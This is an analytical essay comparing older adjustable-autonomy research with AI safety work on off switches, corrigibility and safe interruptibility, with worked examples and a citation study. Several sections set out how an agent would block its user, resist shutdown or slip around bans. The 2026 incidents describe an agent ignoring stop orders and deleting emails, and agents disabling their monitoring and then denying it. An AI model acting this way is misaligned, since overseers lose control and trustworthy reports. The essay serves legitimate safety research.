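In November 2026, Mirsky and colleagues, writing for the community around AAMAS, the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, called questions about an agent's authority "established problems in adjustable autonomy" and described recent security incidents as partly "a failure from the LLM-research community to look back at existing agent literature". An AI safety researcher could reply that two questions are new: whether an agent would resist its overseers, and what happens if its objective is wrong.

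To say that research on adjustable autonomy anticipated the off-switch problem is to make up to six separate claims about the people who did it:

- They asked when an agent should leave a decision with a person.
- They took account of slow answers, interruptions and unavailable people.
- They gave users limits that bind the agent.
- They asked whether an agent would resist intervention.
- They doubted whether the agent's objective was right.
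- They asked whether interruptions distort what an agent learns.

### Leaving decisions with people, and the burden of doing so

The earlier research clearly anticipated the idea of leaving decisions to people, since LookOut and the robot in the off-switch game face almost the same choice. But in the 2002 model of Scerri and colleagues, control moves only when the agent transfers it, whereas an off switch is meant to let a person take control when the agent hasn't offered it.

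The deployed system gave people more power than the model did. Electric Elves users could watch the speaker auctions through a monitoring tool and intervene, and they could ask to delay a meeting without waiting for Friday to ask them. The model has no term for a user who intervenes uninvited, so it can't represent how Friday should respond if Friday calculates that the user is making things worse.

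The older research was ahead on the burden of oversight. By 2002, Scerri and colleagues could calculate the effect of delays and absent users, which the original off-switch game leaves out. This matters in practice because most people who oversee an agent today have trouble with too many questions, not with an agent that resists them. Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a decision to a person achieves little if she lacks the context, time or expertise to make it.

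### A thought experiment: letting the agent block its user

The 2002 model needs two additions before the office program can resist the user. She must be able to stop the program before it announces whether she will attend the meeting, and the program must have a way to block her that carries no penalty, such as ignoring messages from her phone.

In the earlier example, the program's own decision is worth 4. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the user will stop it, and let S be the value of the outcome if she does. Leaving her free to stop it is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × S, while blocking her is worth 4. The better choice depends on how the designer scores a stop:

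| Value of a stop (S) | Leave her free | Block her | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, because nobody makes the decision | 3.6 | 4 | Blocks her |
| 4, the same as the program's decision | 4 | 4 | Has no preference |
| 10, the same as a decision by the user | 4.6 | 4 | Leaves her free, and gains if she becomes more likely to stop it |

More generally, the program should block her if

q × (Q_A − S) > b

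where q is the chance that she will intervene, Q_A is the quality of the program's decision and b is the price of blocking. If blocking is free, the size of q makes no difference. A one-in-a-million chance of a stop would be reason enough.

Scerri and colleagues would most naturally have given a stop a score of zero or less, because it leaves the decision open while people wait in the meeting room.

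The program would block the user only if her order leaves the decision unmade, as a shutdown order does. If she wants to make the decision herself, the program should let her, because Scerri and colleagues assume that her answers are correct, which makes her decision worth 10.

The model therefore produces the resistance problem once the missing actions are added. Scerri and colleagues deserve little credit for this, though, because any model based on expected utility does the same. A route planner, for example, will block its driver if the driver is given a way to stop it and it is given a way to prevent that. Scerri and colleagues had the mathematics to find the problem, but they hadn't posed it.

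### Taking control back after a stop order

The published model lets the agent override a person in one way, by taking back control when she has been silent for too long. This is sensible in the office, since a silent user would most likely want Friday to tell her waiting colleagues something.

Suppose an operator stops an agent to find out what it has been doing. If the designer has treated the stop as an ordinary transfer of control, her silence while she reads the logs counts as a late answer, and the agent would give her less time if she usually investigates more thoroughly and so takes longer. With the exponential wait cost from the earlier example, the agent would wait about 4.6 minutes for an operator who takes five minutes on average, and then resume work. If she takes 20 minutes on average, the agent would resume at once, because the expected gain from waiting is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 per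 minute, which is no more than the rate at which wait costs start to grow.

An operator who orders a stop has made a decision that stands until she lifts it, so her silence afterward doesn't mean that a decision is missing. A user of the 2002 system could have expressed this by forbidding the agent to act alone in any state where a stop is in force. That amounts to strategy H, which Scerri and colleagues rejected for the office. For a shutdown order, a designer has to accept H and try to limit the loss in other ways, such as by giving the agent a safe state in which to stop.

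### Omohundro's argument for self-preservation

The idea of switching off a troublesome machine is older than either field. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. His suggestion leaves open whether a machine would let people turn it off.

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess robot. If the robot is turned off, it plays no more chess, an outcome with very low utility by its own measure, so it will act to prevent this. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes the same argument in terms of expected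 utility and concludes that preventing its own unplugging becomes one of the robot's subgoals.

This is the calculation in the top row of the table, with chess in place of the meeting. Omohundro recognized that it holds for almost any goal, without anyone having to program a wish to survive. He also argued that a capable system will treat restrictions as problems to solve. If its designers stop it from changing its own code, for example, it might build other agents to run the changed version.

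The argument depends on what the system can do and foresee. A chess program that can only choose moves cannot stop someone from unplugging it, however much that would reduce its utility. Friday was in a similar position, since its main options were to ask, wait, postpone, cancel or announce.

### The shutdown criteria of 2015

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the worry into a design problem. They asked for a utility function that meets five criteria:

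1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses its shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

It is hard to remove the incentive to prevent a press without creating an incentive to cause one. If shutdown is worth too little to the agent, it will give up some value to avoid it. In the office example, with a stop worth 0, blocking the user lowers the program's value by 0.3 to 3.7, which is still more than the 3.6 from leaving the user free. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will prefer any action that lowers the chance of a press, even at some loss of value, as long as the value of shutdown is low enough. If shutdown is worth too much, the agent will try to bring it about, perhaps by doing harm on purpose so that its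 programmers press the button.

One remedy, utility indifference, compensates an agent that shuts down with exactly the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, as in the middle row of the table. The agent then has no incentive to prevent a press, but it also has no incentive to stay easy to shut down. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines respond to a shutdown command, because its compensation covers any loss.

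The compensation can also encourage the agent to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the agent receives 10 in compensation when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore expects 10 from building the arm, twice what it expects from watching, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

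Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five criteria. They also explain that older systems did not pose this problem because a simple program is easy to stop with a button. The problem appears only when an agent can consider actions such as disabling its shutdown code or talking its programmers out of pressing the button. This is a fair defence of researchers who built an office assistant in 2000, but it also means that they had no occasion to study the problem.

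### Whether a user's limits would protect an off switch

The safety constraint is the best evidence that the earlier research anticipated the off-switch problem. A user of the extended model could forbid every state in which the program has blocked her. The planning algorithm would remove those states before it calculated any utilities, so the gain of 0.4 from blocking would not affect its choice.

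Soares and colleagues object to penalizing an agent for blocking its shutdown button, and their argument also applies to bans. An agent that still has something to gain by avoiding shutdown has a reason to look for ways around the rule, so the designer has built a system that tries to defeat her. They compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread, when one should fix the heating coil.

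The objection applies even to a program as simple as Friday. If it were banned from blocking its user, it could make its announcement while she is away from her phone and can't stop it. Doing so is worth 4 instead of 3.6 and breaks no rule. Friday already tracked its user's location, so it could have carried out such a plan.

One argument for constraints is that a designer can check 2,800 states for loopholes of this kind and forbid those too. The constraints then give a real guarantee, whereas Soares and colleagues had no working alternative. This argument weakens as the agent becomes more capable, because nobody can list all the ways an agent with access to a computer might make itself harder to stop.

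Giving the limit absolute priority can also cause problems. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use a lot of resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A ban on breaking the switch could also leave the agent with no permitted action, if every action carried some tiny risk of breaking it.

### Doubt about the agent's objective

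The older agents were uncertain about many things, including where their users were and what those users wanted. LookOut's uncertainty about whether its user wanted help resembles the robot's uncertainty in the off-switch game about whether an action is good for the human.

However, neither LookOut nor Friday represented any uncertainty about the scale on which it scored outcomes. Friday's designers tried other weights, so they must have had some doubts, but Friday took the weights as given.

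Telling Friday that the weights were uncertain would not have helped. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if an agent in an MDP can't learn which of several possible reward functions is right, it behaves exactly as it would if given their average. If a postponement were equally likely to reduce utility by 1 or by 3, Friday would act as though it reduced utility by 2. Uncertainty about the objective makes a difference only if the agent can learn about the objective from what people do, such as pressing the off switch.

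The constraints that users could set for Friday came closest to anticipating the off-switch problem. A user who banned lunchtime meetings was in effect telling Friday that its reward function had left something out. Friday obeyed the ban but did not infer what else the user might dislike.

Soares and colleagues argue that even an agent that is uncertain about its utility function may refuse correction. In their example, programmers tell an agent to maximise everybody's internal satisfaction, but the agent is uncertain what produces satisfaction. It will try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will resist anyone who tries to turn it off to stop the drugging. The programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the agent is uncertain only about how to achieve it. LookOut's uncertainty was limited in the same way, though the worst result was an unwanted calendar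 window. The agents in the earlier research were uncertain about what a user wanted on a particular occasion, but not about their own objective.

### What interruptions teach an agent

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, consider an agent that learns from rewards while people sometimes interrupt it. A warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it gets nothing for that trip. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for a sorting job, so the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. Another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

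Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. In their method, an interruption directly replaces the agent's policy with a different one for a while, and the learning algorithm must disregard the forced actions when it estimates how good a situation is.

Q-learning, a standard method, already does so. After each step, it updates its estimates using the best action available next, whatever the agent actually does. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. Suppose the best action in some place is worth 1, but people force the agent to take an action worth 0 half the time. Q-learning will still value the place at 1, but Sarsa will value it at about 0.5, so an agent using Sarsa may learn to avoid it. A simple change to Sarsa corrects this.

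*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment for the problem. The agent can take a longer path to its goal to step on a button that disables interruptions. A safely interruptible agent should not press the button.

Orseau and Armstrong present their results as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown. They prove that even an ideal agent, which learns to behave optimally in every deterministic computable environment, can be safely interruptible. But the guarantee requires the agent to explore enough while it learns, so at first interruptions take effect only with some probability, which rises towards certainty over time. They also assume that the designer has written a correct reward function. If the function is wrong, the agent won't learn this from interruptions, because it disregards them.

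Scerri and colleagues had no reason to ask this question, because Friday's MDP used fixed probabilities and rewards, so interruptions couldn't distort its policy. In later work on adjustable autonomy, agents learn from every refusal and override, because these carry information about what the agent can do safely. Safe interruptibility does the opposite, and each approach is right for some interventions. A delivery robot should learn from being stopped when it is about to cross a road badly, but not from being stopped because of rain. An agent that can't distinguish these cases will sometimes learn the wrong lesson with either approach.

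### Two incidents from 2026

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta AI, connected the open-source agent OpenClaw to her inbox and told it to ask for approval. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she reported in February that it had tried to delete emails anyway and had carried on despite repeated commands to stop. She said it had lost her instruction during context compaction, in which an agent condenses the record of its work to fit its limited memory. She had to shut it down at the computer that was running it. The database describes only an attempt to delete emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* reports that hundreds were lost.

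The loss of Yue's instruction supports the AAMAS researchers. Her rule seems to have existed only as text in the agent's memory. A ban built into Friday's policy, or enforced by separate software, would not disappear when the agent summarised a conversation. Mirsky and colleagues also mention that an agent may already have actions under way when the question of authority arises, which fits Yue's situation.

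The 2002 model does not address Yue's stop commands, because it does not help a user whose agent is already acting. Still, neither entry describes the agent as trying to protect itself, and shutting it down at the computer worked. The agent may have ignored her commands without calculating how a shutdown would affect its task. If so, it failed to obey but did not resist in the way Omohundro predicted. The difference mattered little to Yue, since a stop command sent as a message works only if the agent acts on it.

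In the other case, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them had then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rate the incidents among its most severe. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, wrote that the reason for the behaviour was still unknown.

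One can read this as a problem of authority. The agents had permission to change some things and went beyond it, and a rule against any change to the monitoring might have stopped them. But it also resembles the thought experiment, in which an agent removes a check on its work because the check lowers its expected score and removing it takes little effort. Nobody can say which reading is right without knowing why the agents did it.

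Even so, the safety researchers have the stronger argument about this case. Soares and colleagues had written that a corrigible agent should repair broken safety measures, or at least tell its programmers about them, and should not deceive the programmers. Scerri and colleagues' model can't represent either requirement. Its agent can't make a false report, and the quality of the user's decision may change over time, but not because the agent has hidden something from her. At OpenAI, the agents interfered with the information people needed to decide whether to step in.

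## How often AI safety papers cite this research, and why so rarely

Four AI safety papers that deal at least partly with human control over AI systems contain 268 references in total, none of them about adjustable autonomy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is a broad research agenda on accidents in machine learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game the same year. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which shares three authors with the off-switch paper, is about when a robot should follow a person's orders. The fourth paper is the Oversight Game (Overman and Bayati, 2025).

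| Paper | References | On adjustable autonomy | Weld and Etzioni (1994) | Pynadath and Tambe (2001) | Dated 2002 or earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 170 | 0 | cited | not cited | 28 |
| The off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | 13 | 0 | not cited | not cited | 3 |
| *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli and colleagues) | 23 | 0 | cited | not cited | 5 |
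| The Oversight Game (Overman and Bayati) | 62 | 0 | not cited | not cited | 9 |

Two of the four papers cite Weld and Etzioni's call for agents that avoid harm. None cites the reply by Pynadath and Tambe, who extended the idea to agents that act under uncertainty. The omission is oddest in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which cites two papers on safe exploration in MDPs and two surveys of safe exploration or safe reinforcement learning. Pynadath and Tambe had put safety constraints into an MDP fifteen years earlier.

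Four papers are a small sample. Even if half of all safety papers cited adjustable autonomy, a random sample of four would include no paper that cites it one time in sixteen. These four are also not independent, since two of them share three authors. But their subject is close to adjustable autonomy, so they should be more likely to cite it than a paper on, say, fooling image classifiers. The counts are decent evidence about the off-switch game and related work, but weak evidence about AI safety as a whole.

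One exception is the 2026 work by Wang, Liu and Wang on when agents should ask, which cites the 2002 transfer-of-control model. Whether this is safety research is debatable, because its goal is to reduce losses from delay rather than to keep an agent under control.

Safety researchers also knew that transferring control was a research problem. In their 2015 research priorities, Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark asked for work on identifying when control should pass between people and machines. Amodei et al. and Milli et al. both cite those priorities.

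Citations did run in the other direction. Pynadath and Tambe in 2001, and Scerri and colleagues in 2002, cited earlier work by Russell, who later co-wrote both the off-switch paper and *Should Robots be Obedient?*

### Whether the safety papers ask a different question

Authors rarely say why they didn't cite a work, so any explanation is an inference from what they did cite and how they described their subject.

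Perhaps the safety papers address a different question and so had no need to cite the older research. This is largely true of the off-switch game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a robot has a reason to disable its off switch, and the transfer-of-control model has no switch to disable. "The Off-Switch Game" compares its model with earlier work on self-preservation and shutdown, and with the economics of employers and employees, where incentives are also the main concern. Readers can understand its theorems without knowing about Electric Elves.

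The overlap is greater in the extensions they propose, which are giving the robot more options, adding a second human, and studying a sequence of decisions instead of one. Scerri and colleagues had already done all three, though for an agent that never resists.

The explanation fails for the Oversight Game. Overman and Bayati study when to apply oversight, given that people can't oversee everything, and they distinguish this from research on how to supervise an AI system well. They are mainly concerned with what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control, in which people come to trust an agent too much, or its decisions become too numerous or too complex for them to check. In that scenario, the agent has to decide when to interrupt a busy person, which is the central problem of adjustable autonomy, and there is no conflict over an off switch.

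Overman and Bayati cite safety papers from 2016 and 2018 to support the point that human attention is scarce. In 1999, Horvitz already subtracted a penalty for interrupting the user of LookOut.

The case of Milli and colleagues is less clear. They write that the idea of a usefully disobedient machine is "not new" and credit it to Weld and Etzioni and to a 2007 paper by Scheutz and Crowell on autonomous robots. They also discuss assistive teleoperation, in which a robot combines an operator's commands with its own guess about what the operator wants. So they looked for predecessors and found some in robotics. Anca Dragan, one of the coauthors, had worked on assistive teleoperation, which may be why they included it. Five of the paper's 23 references are to its authors' own work.

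### Different names for the same thing

A researcher who searched for "off switch", "corrigibility" or "interruptibility" would not have found Electric Elves. The older research was also harder to find because it went by several names, including adjustable autonomy, mixed initiative and variable autonomy. Mirsky and colleagues classify transfer-of-control strategies as shared autonomy, and they cite a paper on "sliding autonomy" in route planning for unmanned aircraft.

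Unfamiliar words did not stop Hadfield-Menell and colleagues from using economics. Economists who study how a company can get an employee to act in its interest write about wages and incomplete contracts. Using this work meant treating the human as the company and the robot as the employee, which is a bigger step than connecting "transfer of control" with "deferring to a human". Differences in vocabulary probably matter most to people who rely on keyword searches, and less to people who know the other field or have a colleague who does.

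The off-switch paper also cites a model by Fern and colleagues (2014) of a digital assistant that infers its user's hidden goal, the closest of its 13 references to Friday. According to Overman and Bayati, Fern's group and Hadfield-Menell's group introduced this kind of model independently. In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge Fern's version and explain how their own differs. That they credited overlapping work they knew about in at least one case makes it somewhat more likely that they had never come across transfer-of-control strategies than that they had considered them and judged them irrelevant.

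### Separate conferences, funders and reading lists

Researchers who study agents have their own conference, AAMAS, with its own journal and professional societies. It was formed in 2002 by merging three of their earlier meetings (Botti 2025, *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*). Pynadath and Tambe presented their reply to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms at one of those three, a workshop on agent theories, architectures and languages. The call to arms itself had appeared at AAAI, a general conference on artificial intelligence. This difference in venue could explain why safety researchers cite the call to arms but not the reply.

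The two fields did share some venues, though. AAAI hosted the 1999 symposium on adjustable autonomy and the 2015 workshop where Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility*. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the main article on transfer-of-control strategies and the assistant model by Fern and colleagues. A safety researcher could have found that article on transfer of control without attending AAMAS.

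The two groups also had partly different funders. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thank the Open Philanthropy Project and the Future of Life Institute, which both fund research on the risks of advanced AI. They also thank the National Science Foundation and a Berkeley centre for research on automated driving. Much of the older research was for spacecraft, refineries and naval radars. Funders may influence which researchers meet and read each other's work, but the acknowledgements are not evidence that this happened here.

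Some safety research also began outside universities, in small institutes and on blogs. Amodei and colleagues cite a blog on AI control, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a recording of a *Super Mario World* run that makes the console execute arbitrary code. Researchers in a field with these origins might well share a reading list that leaves out older academic work. The four papers' citations show some sign of such a list. Three of the papers cite *Corrigibility*, three cite Orseau and Armstrong's paper on interruptible agents, and three cite Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though not the same three each time.

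However, the people who wrote the four papers include AI researchers from Berkeley, Google and Stanford. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, which, as Botti points out, defines the field as the study of intelligent agents, so he presumably knew about agents research. More likely, he and his co-authors didn't know one specialised part of it, or didn't think of it when they wrote about switches.

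### Old papers and planning papers

By 2016, the main work on transfer of control was 14 years old, and researchers in a fast-moving field may mostly cite recent papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* fits this pattern, since about 90 of its 170 references date from 2014 or later.

But age alone did not exclude a work, since 45 of the four papers' 268 references, or 17 percent, date from 2002 or earlier. Amodei and colleagues cite a 1923 paper on probability in agricultural experiments, and 11 of their references date from 1999 to 2005, when research on adjustable autonomy was most active. Many of the oldest references in the four papers are to the original source of a standard tool. Overman and Bayati, for example, cite the 1953 paper in which Lloyd Shapley introduced the type of game they use. The transfer-of-control article was no longer new, and it had not become a classic that people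 cite out of habit. Papers in that position may be the least likely to be cited, although four reference lists are too few to establish this as a rule.

Methods changed over the same period. Friday's designers built its model by hand, whereas agents in most recent work learn from data. Overman and Bayati cite a 2002 paper on how agents in a team can learn to play the best equilibrium. Like the transfer-of-control article, published the same year, it concerns agents that share a goal. The most obvious differences are that its agents learn and that it appeared at a machine learning conference. This is consistent with the shift to learning, or the separation between conferences, explaining the neglect, but it is only one pair of papers.

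The shift to learning can't explain the rest of the sample. Weld and Etzioni's agent only plans and does not learn, yet two of the four papers cite their paper. The off-switch game is a decision problem small enough to solve by hand. Milli and colleagues start from a POMDP, which is closely related to the model behind Friday, so they would have understood the older work easily.

### The same complaint about commercial agents

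The neglect is no weaker outside safety research, which suggests that it doesn't come from something particular to the field, such as its funders or origins. Botti complains that companies building agents on large language models have ignored decades of research on agents in general. He argues that much of what they call "agentic AI" is a new name for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. In an example he takes from IBM, a system coordinates separate agents for a home's thermostat, lights and appliances to save energy. Researchers had long studied such systems under the name "multi-agent systems".

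Botti attributes the new vocabulary partly to marketing and partly to a natural cycle in which new communities rediscover old ideas. The new words make the old research harder to find, so people repeat its mistakes. He accepts that language models have made agents far more flexible, and he doesn't think the older field had all the answers.

On safety, he writes that researchers had long used the headings "bounded autonomy" and "adjustable autonomy" to discuss agents becoming uncontrollable. But none of his 26 references is about adjustable autonomy, so readers who took his advice would have to find that literature on their own.

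Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, make much the same complaint but partly blame their own AAMAS community, which they write has "failed to communicate and leverage their own work". They list ten concepts that builders of new agents should take from the older research, including negotiation, trust, social norms, and reasoning about what others believe. Adjustable autonomy is not among the ten and doesn't appear in their references.

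This is surprising because several of their examples could have come from Electric Elves. In one, calendar agents vote on a meeting time, and in another, an agent can't get an appointment with the right person and books one with somebody else who is free. The two researchers prefer a traditional agent, which asks its user when it has no appropriate action and lets her solve the problem right away. That is the old ability test for handing over a decision, and it assumes that she answers. Friday's designers had already seen that assumption fail in 2000. Since even two researchers who set out to remind others of forgotten work overlooked this research, its absence from safety papers needs no special explanation.

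Mirsky and colleagues do cite this research, including the 2002 model and the 2009 version of RIAACT. Their 158 references also include the paper that introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but not the off-switch game, *Corrigibility*, or Orseau and Armstrong's work on interruptions. All three bear on how much authority an agent should have, one of their main subjects. A safety researcher could fairly say that they too had overlooked existing work.

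The difference in subject is probably enough to explain why the off-switch game paper does not cite this research. For the Oversight Game, the most likely explanation is that its authors did not know the older work. Adjustable autonomy was a small topic with several names, even agents researchers often forget it, and people tend to cite what they and their colleagues have read. Funders and origins outside universities may also have contributed, but there is little evidence that they did.

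### What the omission cost

It is hard to show that the omission did any harm. The clearest proof would be an error that the older research would have prevented, but none of the four safety papers has an obvious one. One can point only to delay and some missed connections.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left sequences of decisions to future work, and Overman and Bayati published a sequential version in 2025. If Overman and Bayati had read the transfer-of-control article, they might have let their agent wait longer or postpone an action. But they describe their model as minimal, so they might have left these options out anyway.

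A more interesting loss concerns the quality of human orders. Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it can expect from using its own judgement instead of always following orders. In their model, the human knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot learns her preferences from her orders. They prove that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human makes mistakes. This result holds only if the robot's model of her is right. If the model leaves out something she cares about, the robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys.

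All their experiments use a simulated human whose tendency to make mistakes stays fixed. Schurr and colleagues had measured almost the same quantity with real people in their 2005 fire-engine experiment, where commanders mostly helped small teams and hurt large ones. An overseer's usefulness may therefore depend on how many agents she directs. A designer who measured her usefulness with one robot and then gave her ten would overestimate how much to rely on her.

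Milli and colleagues also found a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. Suppose a person orders a dish that is more expensive, slower to make and less tasty than another on the menu. She may have an allergy, but a robot that considers only price, speed and taste, and assumes that she wants a cheap, quick and tasty meal, can't explain her choice. The robot therefore obeys every order for a trial period and checks how many it could have explained. If too many remain unexplained, it keeps obeying. In their simulation, a trial of ten orders was enough to improve the results of robots with incomplete models, and it did no lasting harm to those with complete ones.

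Milli and colleagues' robot can detect a possible gap in its reward function, but its user has no direct way to tell it what is missing. In Electric Elves, users could tell the agent, Friday, about such a gap by adding constraints, but Friday couldn't detect one by itself. An agent with both abilities could notice an order it can't explain, obey it, and then ask whether it is missing a rule.

Botti's warning about repeated mistakes applies better to products than to safety papers. Claude Code's original approval prompts left the agent waiting when the user was absent, a problem Electric Elves had a quarter of a century earlier.

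Agents researchers have also lost out. Mirsky and colleagues require an agent to respect its user's limits even if it can predict how to gain more authority, but they don't explain how to meet this requirement. Soares and colleagues tried and failed to write a utility function for shutdown, and their attempts show where a designer starting from the AAMAS proposal is likely to run into trouble.
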